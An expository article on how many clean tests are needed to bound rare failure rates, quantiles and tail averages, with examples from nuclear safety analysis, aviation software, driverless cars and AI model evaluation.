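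If each test fails with probability p, the number of failures in n tests has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). To detect a difference of ε in p, the expected difference in the counts, nε, has to exceed this standard deviation, so n has to be larger than about p(1 − p)/ε². That is roughly 1/ε when p is about as small as ε, and 1/(4ε²) when p is near one half. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, so the number of tests it requires is always proportional to 1/ε², whereas the binomial bound adapts to the number of failures seen.

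A clean record can also improve the bound on the mean. If all 1,000 severities are exactly 0, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of uses score above 0, so the mean severity is at most 0.003. For the same results, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.039, and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.009.

However, the smaller number of tests is enough only if the system passes all of them, and even a system that meets the target may not. A system with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the target, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. For a 95% chance, its failure probability would have to be about 1 in 58,000. Allowing some failures makes good systems more likely to pass but requires more tests. With 17,000 tests and up to 10 failures allowed, the tester can make the same claim, and the system with a failure probability of 0.0005 passes about 76% of the time.

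Comparing two systems also takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes 299 clean tests.

### Tolerance limits in factories, control systems and reactors

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out sample sizes of this kind in 1941, after Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Wilks's answer was the tolerance limit, a value calculated from a sample so that, at a stated confidence level, at least a stated share of the population falls within it. For example, if an inspector measures 59 randomly chosen bolts, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of all the bolts are no wider than the widest of the 59. To say with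 the same confidence that at least 95% of the bolts lie between the narrowest and the widest in the sample, the inspector needs to measure 93, because bolts can fall outside the limits at either end.

Control engineers face a version of this problem because they often know a machine's properties, such as its masses and stiffnesses, only to within a range, and want to know how badly a controller could perform across all possible combinations. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo and colleagues, 1997) finds that engineers need to try far fewer random combinations than classical results had suggested. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) gives two reasons for settling for a probabilistic answer: the exact worst case can be too hard to compute, and the upper limits that engineers can compute may be far too pessimistic.

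The two kinds of bound also require different numbers of samples in control software. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes a toolbox that its developers tried on a satellite. To estimate worst-case performance, the toolbox takes the worst result among the samples and chooses the number of samples using the ratio of logarithms given above, which engineers call the log-over-log bound. To estimate the probability that the satellite meets a given performance level, it uses a Chernoff bound, which requires a number of samples that grows with 1/ε², as Hoeffding's inequality does.

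Nuclear engineers use Wilks's method to study accidents in which a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. Under one US safety limit, the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C). Engineers simulate the accident on a computer, but they don't know some inputs exactly, such as the reactor power and the water temperature. They draw all the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and after 59 runs they compare the highest tube temperature with the limit.

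The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the method to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019). *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* describes its use by the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and explains that a full random simulation would have taken too many runs of a slow program. The number 59 doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, because the proof concerns only the output.

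Zhang, Bayless and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting Rods Selection in Large Break LOCA Analysis with the RELAP5-3D Code*, call analyses of this kind the de facto industry standard for loss-of-coolant accidents. They varied 11 inputs and tracked two outputs, the temperature and oxidation of the tubes, each relative to its limit. They needed 93 runs to state that 95% of simulated accidents stay below the highest values seen for both outputs, and they did 93 at each of seven points in the fuel cycle. If they had only counted the runs that broke either limit, 59 clean runs would have been enough.

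The 95% refers to simulated accidents with inputs drawn from distributions the engineers chose. Zhang and colleagues drew each input separately, ignoring any dependence between them, and cut off extreme values of the normally distributed inputs. If real accidents combine bad conditions more often than the simulated ones do, the guarantee does not cover them.

*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticises the 59-run method because repeating the analysis can give a considerably different maximum. Pál and Makai demonstrated this variation in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (2002) by replacing the reactor program with random numbers from a known distribution, in which 95% of values are below 27.7. They used samples of 58, rounding down the required 58.4, which gives a confidence level of 94.9%. The highest value in their first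 sample was 45.0. In 1,000 more samples of the same size, the highest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and 224 were above 45.0.

The guarantee held up well, with 949 of the 1,000 sample maxima above 27.7, almost exactly the expected number. But an engineer with a safety limit of 50 would have accepted the system after the first sample and rejected it after some of the others. The method controls how often results exceed the reported value, but that value can vary nearly sixfold without breaking the guarantee.

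With more runs, the engineer can choose a less extreme limit at the same 95% confidence. The limit can be the second-highest result of 93 runs or the third-highest of 124. On average, 1.7% of the distribution lies above the highest of 59 results, 2.1% above the second-highest of 93, and 2.4% above the third-highest of 124. The limit moves closer to the 95% quantile and depends less on a single extreme run.

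### What the confidence level does not mean

After 299 clean tests, a tester can state with 95% confidence that a system fails in less than 1% of uses. The 95% describes how reliably the method gives true bounds across many testers, not the probability that this system is safe, or even that it fails in less than 1% of uses. If a system fails in exactly 1% of uses, about 5% of testers who run 299 tests will get a clean record and report a false bound. The other 95% will see at least one failure and report a higher bound, which will be true.

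The probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the bound depends on how common bad systems are, even when the test and the 95% confidence level stay the same. Suppose bad systems fail in exactly 1% of uses and the rest never fail. If 10% of systems are bad, about 0.5% of those that pass 299 tests are bad, but if 99% are bad, that share rises to about 83%.

Kaur measures how much a clean record should change a tester's beliefs by comparing two possible harm rates, one twice the other. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by about a quarter, and the odds that it is 0.01% rather than 0.005% barely change. A tester who was worried about a very rare harm before the test should be almost as worried afterwards.

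The two meanings are easy to confuse because the numbers can nearly coincide. Pál and Makai also give a Bayesian formula, which assumes at the start that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the failure probability is below ε is then 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. Under this assumption, 58 clean tests do give a 95% probability that the system fails in less than 5% of uses. But the same assumption implies that, before any testing, there is a 50% chance that the system fails in more than half of all uses and only a 0.1% chance that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Few developers would accept either figure for a product nearly ready for release, and different starting beliefs would give a different probability from the same 58 tests.

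## From thousands of tests to millions of uses

A bound on the failure probability applies to a single use, but developers also need to know what will happen over all the uses together. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the expected number of failures is N times p.

| Failure probability | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one |
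|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 (System B) | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |

A system whose failure rate equals the 0.3% bound from 1,000 tests without a failure would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Even System B, which usually passes all 1,000 tests, would fail about ten times.

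### How many clean tests a failure-free run requires

Suppose a developer expects N uses and wants a 95% chance that none of them fails. The failure probability p then has to be low enough that (1 − p)ᴺ is at least 0.95. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs n clean tests, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, as in the rule of three. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other removes p:

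n/N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The developer therefore needs about 58 clean tests for every future use, or 58 million tests for a million uses. This is essentially the rule of 59. If we treat each block of N uses as a single test, the developer is trying to show that at most 5% of blocks contain a failure, which takes 59 clean blocks.

| Chance of no failure in N uses | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
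|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3N |
| 90% | 28N |
| 95% | 58N |
| 99% | 298N |

As with smaller tests, a system must be far better than the target to be likely to pass. For a 95% chance of passing all 58 million tests, it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 1.1 billion.

### The worst test result and the worst future result

A similar limit applies to severity. Suppose ties have probability zero, and the N future uses come from the same distribution as the n tests. If we put all n + N results together, the highest is equally likely to be any one of them. The worst future result therefore exceeds the worst test result with probability

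N / (n + N)

After 1,000 tests, the chance that a million uses will produce a result worse than any test result is 99.9%. On average, about 999 of the million uses will do so. Even after a million tests, the chance that a million uses will produce a new worst result is 50%.

The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the results wouldn't change their joint probabilities; it doesn't need independence. If ties are possible, the probability is at most N/(n + N), and for System A, which always scores 0, it is zero. The formula also doesn't measure how much worse the new result will be. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the highest of 1,000 test results is already about 0.999 on average, so a new record would hardly matter.

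Bringing N/(n + N) down to 5% takes 19N tests, about a third of the 58N above. The 19N figure allows a 5% chance that the tests come out clean and a later use then fails. The 58N figure is for a stricter claim, which allows a 5% chance of a misleadingly clean test record and, separately, a 5% chance of failure in use.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers ran into this limit when they began to rely on software for critical functions. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft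 has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculate how much testing such a requirement would need. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. For the chance of failure during the flight to stay at one in a billion, the chance of failure per input has to be below 3 in 10¹⁵. A tester running one copy of such a system in real time would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

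Faster testing can help. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But slow systems usually do more computing per input, and someone also has to check each answer.

Another approach is to fix every bug that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had lowered one program's failure probability per input to 0.0008. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The frequent bugs tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

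Their own Bayesian calculation represents ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally likely before testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which has the same form as the exchangeability result. A thousand failure-free hours give a 50% chance of another thousand, but a 0.1% chance of another million. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first have to observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years on one machine.

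Engineers also tried combining several programs, each written by a different team. If two programs each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together on only 1 in 100 million. But in experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because inputs that are difficult for one team's program tend to be difficult for the other's. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more cautious approach in British nuclear guidelines, under which safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Testers can verify that figure with about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the plant relies on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability it needs.

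In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, since what a tester can show depends on the system and the budget. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one in a billion demands, which was 100 times stricter than the limit for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

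### How many miles show that a car is safe

Human drivers set a less extreme standard, but still one that is hard to test against. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
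|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show that the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to detect a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures are for 95% confidence, and the last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving them before release. When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

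*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates from RAND and two car-industry companies rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a record with no deaths. It matters little for the 11 billion, because the cars would have about 100 deaths over that distance. It matters more for very safe cars. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for detecting an improvement gives only 70 million miles, which can't be right because even a record with no deaths takes 275 million.

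Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has now driven about 200 times as far as Google had then. Its cars covered 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

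A count of 185 is large enough to estimate the reduction fairly precisely. Chance variation in that count alone would put the reduction between about 79% and 84%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance, and this gap is also far too large to be chance.

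For injuries, the choice of benchmark adds more uncertainty than the number of miles. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 0.77 reported injuries per million miles in Kalra and Paddock's national data. The two rates count different things, and Waymo drives mainly in cities, so a higher benchmark may well be fair. But Waymo's rate, about 0.7 per million miles, is well below 3.8 and only slightly below 0.77.

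Serious crashes are rarer, so the evidence on them is weaker. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) gives the company's figure. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had 3. That is a 95% reduction, but a count of 3 can vary so much by chance that the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

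Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths per mile than the 2013 national average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had none, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, still just above the human rate. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. If Waymo changed its software along the way, the evidence is weaker still, because a different system drove the earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that running the new version for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it.

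### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A tester who has sorted the known failures into kinds may also want to know how common the kinds they haven't seen yet are. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple estimate while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The chance that the next result is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of results.

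The reasoning again uses exchangeability. Each of the n results is equally likely to have come last, and the last result was of a new kind if and only if that kind appears once in the sample. Suppose a tester has collected 200 failures, and 12 kinds of failure appear once each. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then 12/200, or 6%.

This 6% is the total for all unseen kinds. It could be a single kind that makes up 6% of failures, or 600 kinds that make up 0.01% each. The estimate also doesn't help when every test comes back harmless. If all 1,000 results are "harmless", no kind appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of anything new is zero.

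*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) instead bounds the probability of the most likely unseen kind of failure. If there are k possible kinds, the tester could apply the rule of three to each and divide the permitted 5% error among them, which gives an upper bound of ln(20k)/n after n tests. After 1,000 tests, this is about 1.0% for 1,000 kinds and 1.2% for 10,000. The bound grows with k, and testers often don't know how many kinds of failure are possible.

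Painsky's bound doesn't depend on k. After 1,000 tests, his formula gives a probability of at most 0.78% for the most likely unseen kind, with 95% confidence, even if the number of possible kinds is unlimited. This works because each test shows exactly one kind of result, so the probabilities of all the kinds add up to 1. At most 100 kinds can therefore have a probability of 1% or more, however many rarer ones there are.

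Painsky's example is a 2006 report on cancer among Māori women and girls under 30 in New Zealand. It recorded 58 new cases and listed 75 types of cancer, 38 of which had no cases. The formula gives an upper bound of about 9% on the share of cases of any one missing type. The 0.78% bound for 1,000 tests is also high for public use, since a kind of failure with that probability would occur about 7,800 times in a million uses.

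The result changes if one test can show several kinds of failure. A single conversation with a chatbot might contain a false statement, a leaked password and an insult. The probabilities of the different kinds can then add up to more than 1. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this case no useful bound chosen before testing can hold for every unlimited set of kinds.

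A kind of failure that occurs independently in 1% of uses has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 tests. If there are 100,000 such kinds, the chance that at least one never appears is 98.7%. With enough kinds, at least one is also likely to be missed even if each occurs in 10% or 90% of uses, so a bound fixed in advance on how often a missed failure can occur would have to be 100%.

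However, a tester would notice if a system had 100,000 failures of this sort, because each test would show about 1,000 of them. Colombi and colleagues therefore derive a valid bound from the average number of kinds of failure seen per test. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 0.86% if the average is 2 and 1.4% if it is 1,000. They assume that the kinds occur independently and that the true average is finite. When they applied the method to mutations in four types of cancer, the upper bounds on the share of patients who could have any one undiscovered mutation were all below 5%, and close to 1% for breast cancer.

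### What earlier evidence can add

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety describes work with colleagues on Kalra and Paddock's problem. The contributor points out that nobody would put a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, so the team asked how much accident-free driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence.

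An example from Littlewood and Strigini shows how heavily such a claim depends on beliefs held before testing. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and its developer wants to claim a 50% chance that it will run for another million. Starting from ignorance, as above, the chance is only 0.1%. Some starting beliefs do lead to 50%, but in the example closest to ignorance, the developer must believe before testing that the program has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test then adds only four percentage points.

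The developer therefore needs good grounds for the starting belief, and the development method's record could provide them. If a method has produced ten products and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini would use Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from ignorance about the success rate and puts the chance of another success after n straight successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity.

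Few people can state a complete set of starting beliefs, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes one or two statements that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them. For example, the assessor might be confident to degree θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most some higher value B. The least favourable beliefs put all of θ exactly at ε, where a clean record is least likely among the good values, and the rest just above B, where a clean record is most likely among the bad ones. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure probability is at most B is therefore at least

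θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − B)ⁿ)

We can apply this to driving deaths. Let B be the death rate for human drivers and ε a tenth of it. The table shows how many miles the cars must drive without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Initial confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death |
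|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 76 million miles, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who starts with 50% needs slightly more than 275 million. The requirement also depends on ε, and it rises from 76 million miles to 137 million if the assessor is 90% confident only that the death rate is at most half the human rate. The method is conservative about whatever the assessor doesn't specify, but it offers no protection if the stated 90% is too high.

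Evidence about how engineers built a system can also support the belief that it has no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice supports this belief rather than any particular failure rate. Suppose a developer is 50% confident that a system can never fail and doesn't specify how the other 50% is spread over possible failure rates. Even under the least favourable spread, n clean tests give at least an 83% chance of n further uses without failure, compared with 50% for a tester who starts from ignorance. But 1,000 clean tests raise the guaranteed chance of a million future uses without failure only from 50% to 50.2%.

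## Quantiles, tail averages and consistency scores

Several measures lie between the mean and the worst case. A quantile is the severity that a stated share of uses do not exceed, and a tail average is the average severity of the remaining uses. For scores between 0 and 1, a tester can bound both without knowing the shape of the distribution. Developers of AI models also use consistency scores, which count a task as solved only if the model gets it right on every one of several tries.

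### Bounding a quantile from ordered results

The highest of 299 independent results is a 95% upper bound on the 99% quantile. With more tests, the tester can use a less extreme result, by a rule that Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply to robots. The tester puts the n results in order from lowest to highest. To bound the quantile at level τ with confidence 1 − δ, the tester finds the smallest k for which

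B(n, τ, k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ

and reports the kth result. B is the binomial sum from the rule for tests with failures, here giving the chance that at most k − 1 of n results fall below the quantile if each does so with probability τ. The rule works because the kth result is too low only if at least k results fall below the true quantile. Each result does so with probability at most τ, so the chance of this is at most δ.

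Of 1,000 results, about ten should lie at or above the true 99% quantile. The chance that four or fewer do is only 2.9%, so the fifth-highest result is a 95% upper bound on the quantile. The sixth-highest is not, because the chance that five or fewer do is 6.6%. With 10,000 results, the bound is the 84th-highest. For the 99.9% quantile, 1,000 results are too few for any 95% upper bound, since even the highest is below that quantile 37% of the time.

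The impossibility proof for the worst case doesn't apply to quantiles, because rare failures can move a quantile only slightly up the original distribution. If we mix in a 1 in 1,000 chance of severity 1, the new 99% quantile is the old 99.1% quantile. The tester allows for this by reporting a slightly higher result.

A small change in probability can mean a large change in severity. If a system scores 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, its 99% quantile is 0 at a failure probability of 0.9% and 1 at 1.1%. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) show in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* that the accuracy of a sample quantile depends on how much probability lies near the true one. The ordered-results rule is valid however much that is, but its bound may jump from 0 to 1 between test runs.

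Some researchers bound quantiles by putting a band of constant width around the sample's distribution, as Anderson's method does for the mean. This approach needs about 15,000 tests to give any upper bound on the 99% quantile with 95% confidence, while the ordered-results rule needs 299. Vincent and colleagues trace the ordered-results rule back to 1945 and remark that many practitioners seem not to know it.

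### What the tail average adds

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the results above it are. If an update turns every mild failure in the worst 1% of uses into a disaster, the 99% quantile stays the same, but the tail average, or CVaR, rises. The CVaR at share α is the average severity of the worst share α of uses, which equals the average of all the quantiles from level 1 − α up to 1. If tied results straddle the boundary, only enough of them count to make up the share α.

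System B's worst 1% of uses consists of the 0.001% of all uses with severity 1 and another 0.999% with severity 0, so its 1% tail average is 0.00001/0.01, or 0.001. The table compares System B with a new System C, which has severity 0.001 on one use in 100 and 0 on the rest.

| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
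| Average of the worst 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.001 |

System C never causes more than trivial harm, yet it has the same mean, 99% quantile and 1% tail average as System B. An operator who wants to know the severity that 99 uses in 100 won't exceed needs the quantile, while one who has to pay for the damage from the worst 1% needs the tail average. If a single result of severity 1 is unacceptable, neither number is enough, because both are close to 0 for System B.

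### How many tests a tail average needs

To estimate the 1% tail average from 10,000 tests, the tester averages the highest 100 results. The other 9,900 only help to locate the cutoff. The estimate is therefore about as uncertain as a mean over 100 results, or over αn results in general. In large samples, its standard error is about

√((s² + (1 − α)d²) / (αn))

where s is the standard deviation of severity within the worst share α, and d is the distance from the cutoff to the tail average. The s² term comes from chance variation in how severe the tail results are. The d² term comes from variation in how many of the n results belong to the tail.

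Suppose 99% of a system's severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the other 1% evenly from 0.5 to 1. The true 1% tail average is 0.75. After 10,000 tests, the estimate of this average has a standard error of 0.029, or a rough 95% margin of ±0.06. The margin for the mean from the same tests is ±0.003.

These margins rely on the normal approximation, which can fail badly when failures are rare. Vincent and colleagues state a bound that holds at every sample size, equivalent to one that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019. It needs a known ceiling U on severity and a confidence level of at least 50%:

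upper bound = (ε × U + T) / α, with ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here T is the sum of the highest (α − ε)n results, divided by n. If (α − ε)n is not a whole number, the next highest result counts in part. In effect, the tester takes the worst share α of the sample, replaces the mildest results in it with the ceiling, and averages. The replaced results make up a share ε of the whole sample.

With 10,000 tests at 95% confidence, ε is 1.2%. That is more than the whole 1% tail, so the bound equals the ceiling. It drops below the ceiling only after about 15,000 tests, and in the example it is still about 0.91 after 100,000. The bound is again loose because the formula uses a constant-width band, and near the top of the distribution the number of results above a given severity varies much less than the band allows for.

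A tester can get a tighter bound from another formula for the tail average, which Kolla and colleagues use. It divides the average excess over a cutoff v, taken across all uses, by α and then adds v. Results below v have an excess of 0. Any cutoff other than the true quantile gives a value at least as high, so the tester can fix a cutoff before testing and still get a valid upper bound. The average excess is a mean of bounded scores, and the empirical Bernstein bound suits it because most of those scores are 0. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a sample that matches the true distribution, this bound is 0.87 after 10,000 tests and 0.78 after 100,000.

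When all 1,000 results are exactly 0, the rule of three gives a simpler bound. By that rule, up to 0.3% of uses could still score above 0. Even if all of those score 1, the average of the worst 1% is at most 0.3. The table extends this calculation to other shares.

| Share α | System B's tail average | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean tests | After 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
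| 1% | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As α approaches zero, the tail average approaches the worst case, and no method can keep the bound from becoming useless. Suppose a system scores 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. Its tail average at share α is 1, but it passes all n tests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 90% for α = 0.01% and 1,000 tests. By the same argument as for the worst case, any valid 95% upper bound must then equal 1 at least 94% of the time, even for System A.

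### Costs without a ceiling

The quantile rule doesn't need a ceiling on costs because it uses only the order of the results, but a tail average needs a ceiling or some other limit on extreme outcomes, for the same reason a mean does. Vincent and colleagues create a ceiling by clipping costs at a chosen level.

Kolla and colleagues instead assume the tails are light. A sub-Gaussian outcome, for example, has tails that thin out at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Suppose the worst outcomes occur in 1 in 1,000 uses, and the tester has seen none of them. If outcomes are sub-Gaussian, these add at most about 0.37σ to the 1% tail average, but they could add 3.2σ if the tester knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ.

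As printed, the main bound in the 2018 paper can't be used for sub-Gaussian costs. It requires σ to be smaller than (v − μ)/√(2 ln(1/α)), where μ is the mean and v is the cutoff, but a sub-Gaussian cost has σ at least that large by definition, so no distribution meets the condition. Limiting the tail is still a sound idea, as the figure of 0.37σ shows.

Heavy tails also make the tail average slower to estimate. Suppose the chance of a cost above x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. The costs then have a finite mean but an infinite variance, and the typical error of the tail average shrinks with the cube root of the number of tests. Halving the error takes eight times as many tests, instead of the four times needed when the variance is finite. If the chance falls only in proportion to 1/x, the tail average is infinite at every share. A tester can sometimes learn how heavy the tail is by fitting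 a model to the highest costs, but that adds an assumption about the tail's shape.

### Four bounds for simulated robots

Vincent and colleagues tested bounds on all four quantities (mean, quantile, tail average and failure probability) in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot followed a fixed plan of movements from a slightly random starting position, and the cost was lower when it moved further forward and used less effort. For each bound, they ran the robot 100 times and computed an upper limit at 80% confidence. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs and compared the limits with a near-exact value from 10,000 runs.

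| Quantity | Robot | How 100 runs give the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Ant | 9% of the weight goes on the ceiling |
| 70% quantile | Half Cheetah | The 75th result in order |
| Average of the worst 30% | Swimmer | 30% of the weight goes on the ceiling |
| Failure probability | Ant | The binomial bound on the number of failures |

All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, as the theory guarantees. Vincent and colleagues describe the bounds on the quantile and the failure probability as quite tight and the other two as somewhat loose. The difference comes from the weights in the table. With so few runs, the formula for the tail average treats nearly a third of the tail as if it had the highest possible cost.

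These were mild targets. For 1,000 clean tests at 95% confidence, the same four rules give upper bounds of 0.039 on the mean severity, 0 on the 99% quantile, 1 on the 1% tail average and 0.3% on the failure probability. System B also meets the quantile bound of 0, which looks the most impressive of the four.

The guarantees also assume that the simulator matches reality. If the simulator might overstate the share of runs below some cost by up to half a percentage point, Vincent and colleagues would bound the simulated 99.5% quantile to cover the real 99% quantile. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the tester has to report the second-highest result instead of the fifth-highest.

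Choosing among several plans calls for another correction. Vincent and colleagues compared 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand, ran each one 30 times, and picked the plan with the lowest upper bound on its 70% quantile. The lowest of 20 bounds is likely to come from a lucky set of runs. If the plans were all equally good and each bound held with 80% confidence, the lowest would hold only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the time. Restoring 80% confidence for the chosen plan requires 98.9% confidence in each bound, which means reporting the fourth-highest of the 30 results instead of the seventh-highest. In 500 repetitions of the egg experiment, only the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time.

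### Getting it right every time

Testers can also estimate the average severity of the worst of k independent results, which equals the mean when k is 1 and rises towards the worst case as k grows. For System B, this average is 0.0001 for ten tries and about 0.01 for 1,000. Unseen failures with probability p can raise it by at most kp, so a tester can bound it without further assumptions by splitting the tests into blocks of k and averaging the highest severity from each block. However, n tests yield only n/k blocks.

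With yes-or-no results, the corresponding measure is the chance of success on all k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance is qᵏ. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, makes the same point about tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, a model has less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake, if mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them.

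Repeated tries at the same question are often far from independent. Suppose a model gets the same half of its questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. Its accuracy on single tries is 50%, and so is its rate of four correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 50% chance on every try has the same accuracy, but it gets four in a row right only about 6% of the time. A tester has to repeat questions to tell the two models apart.

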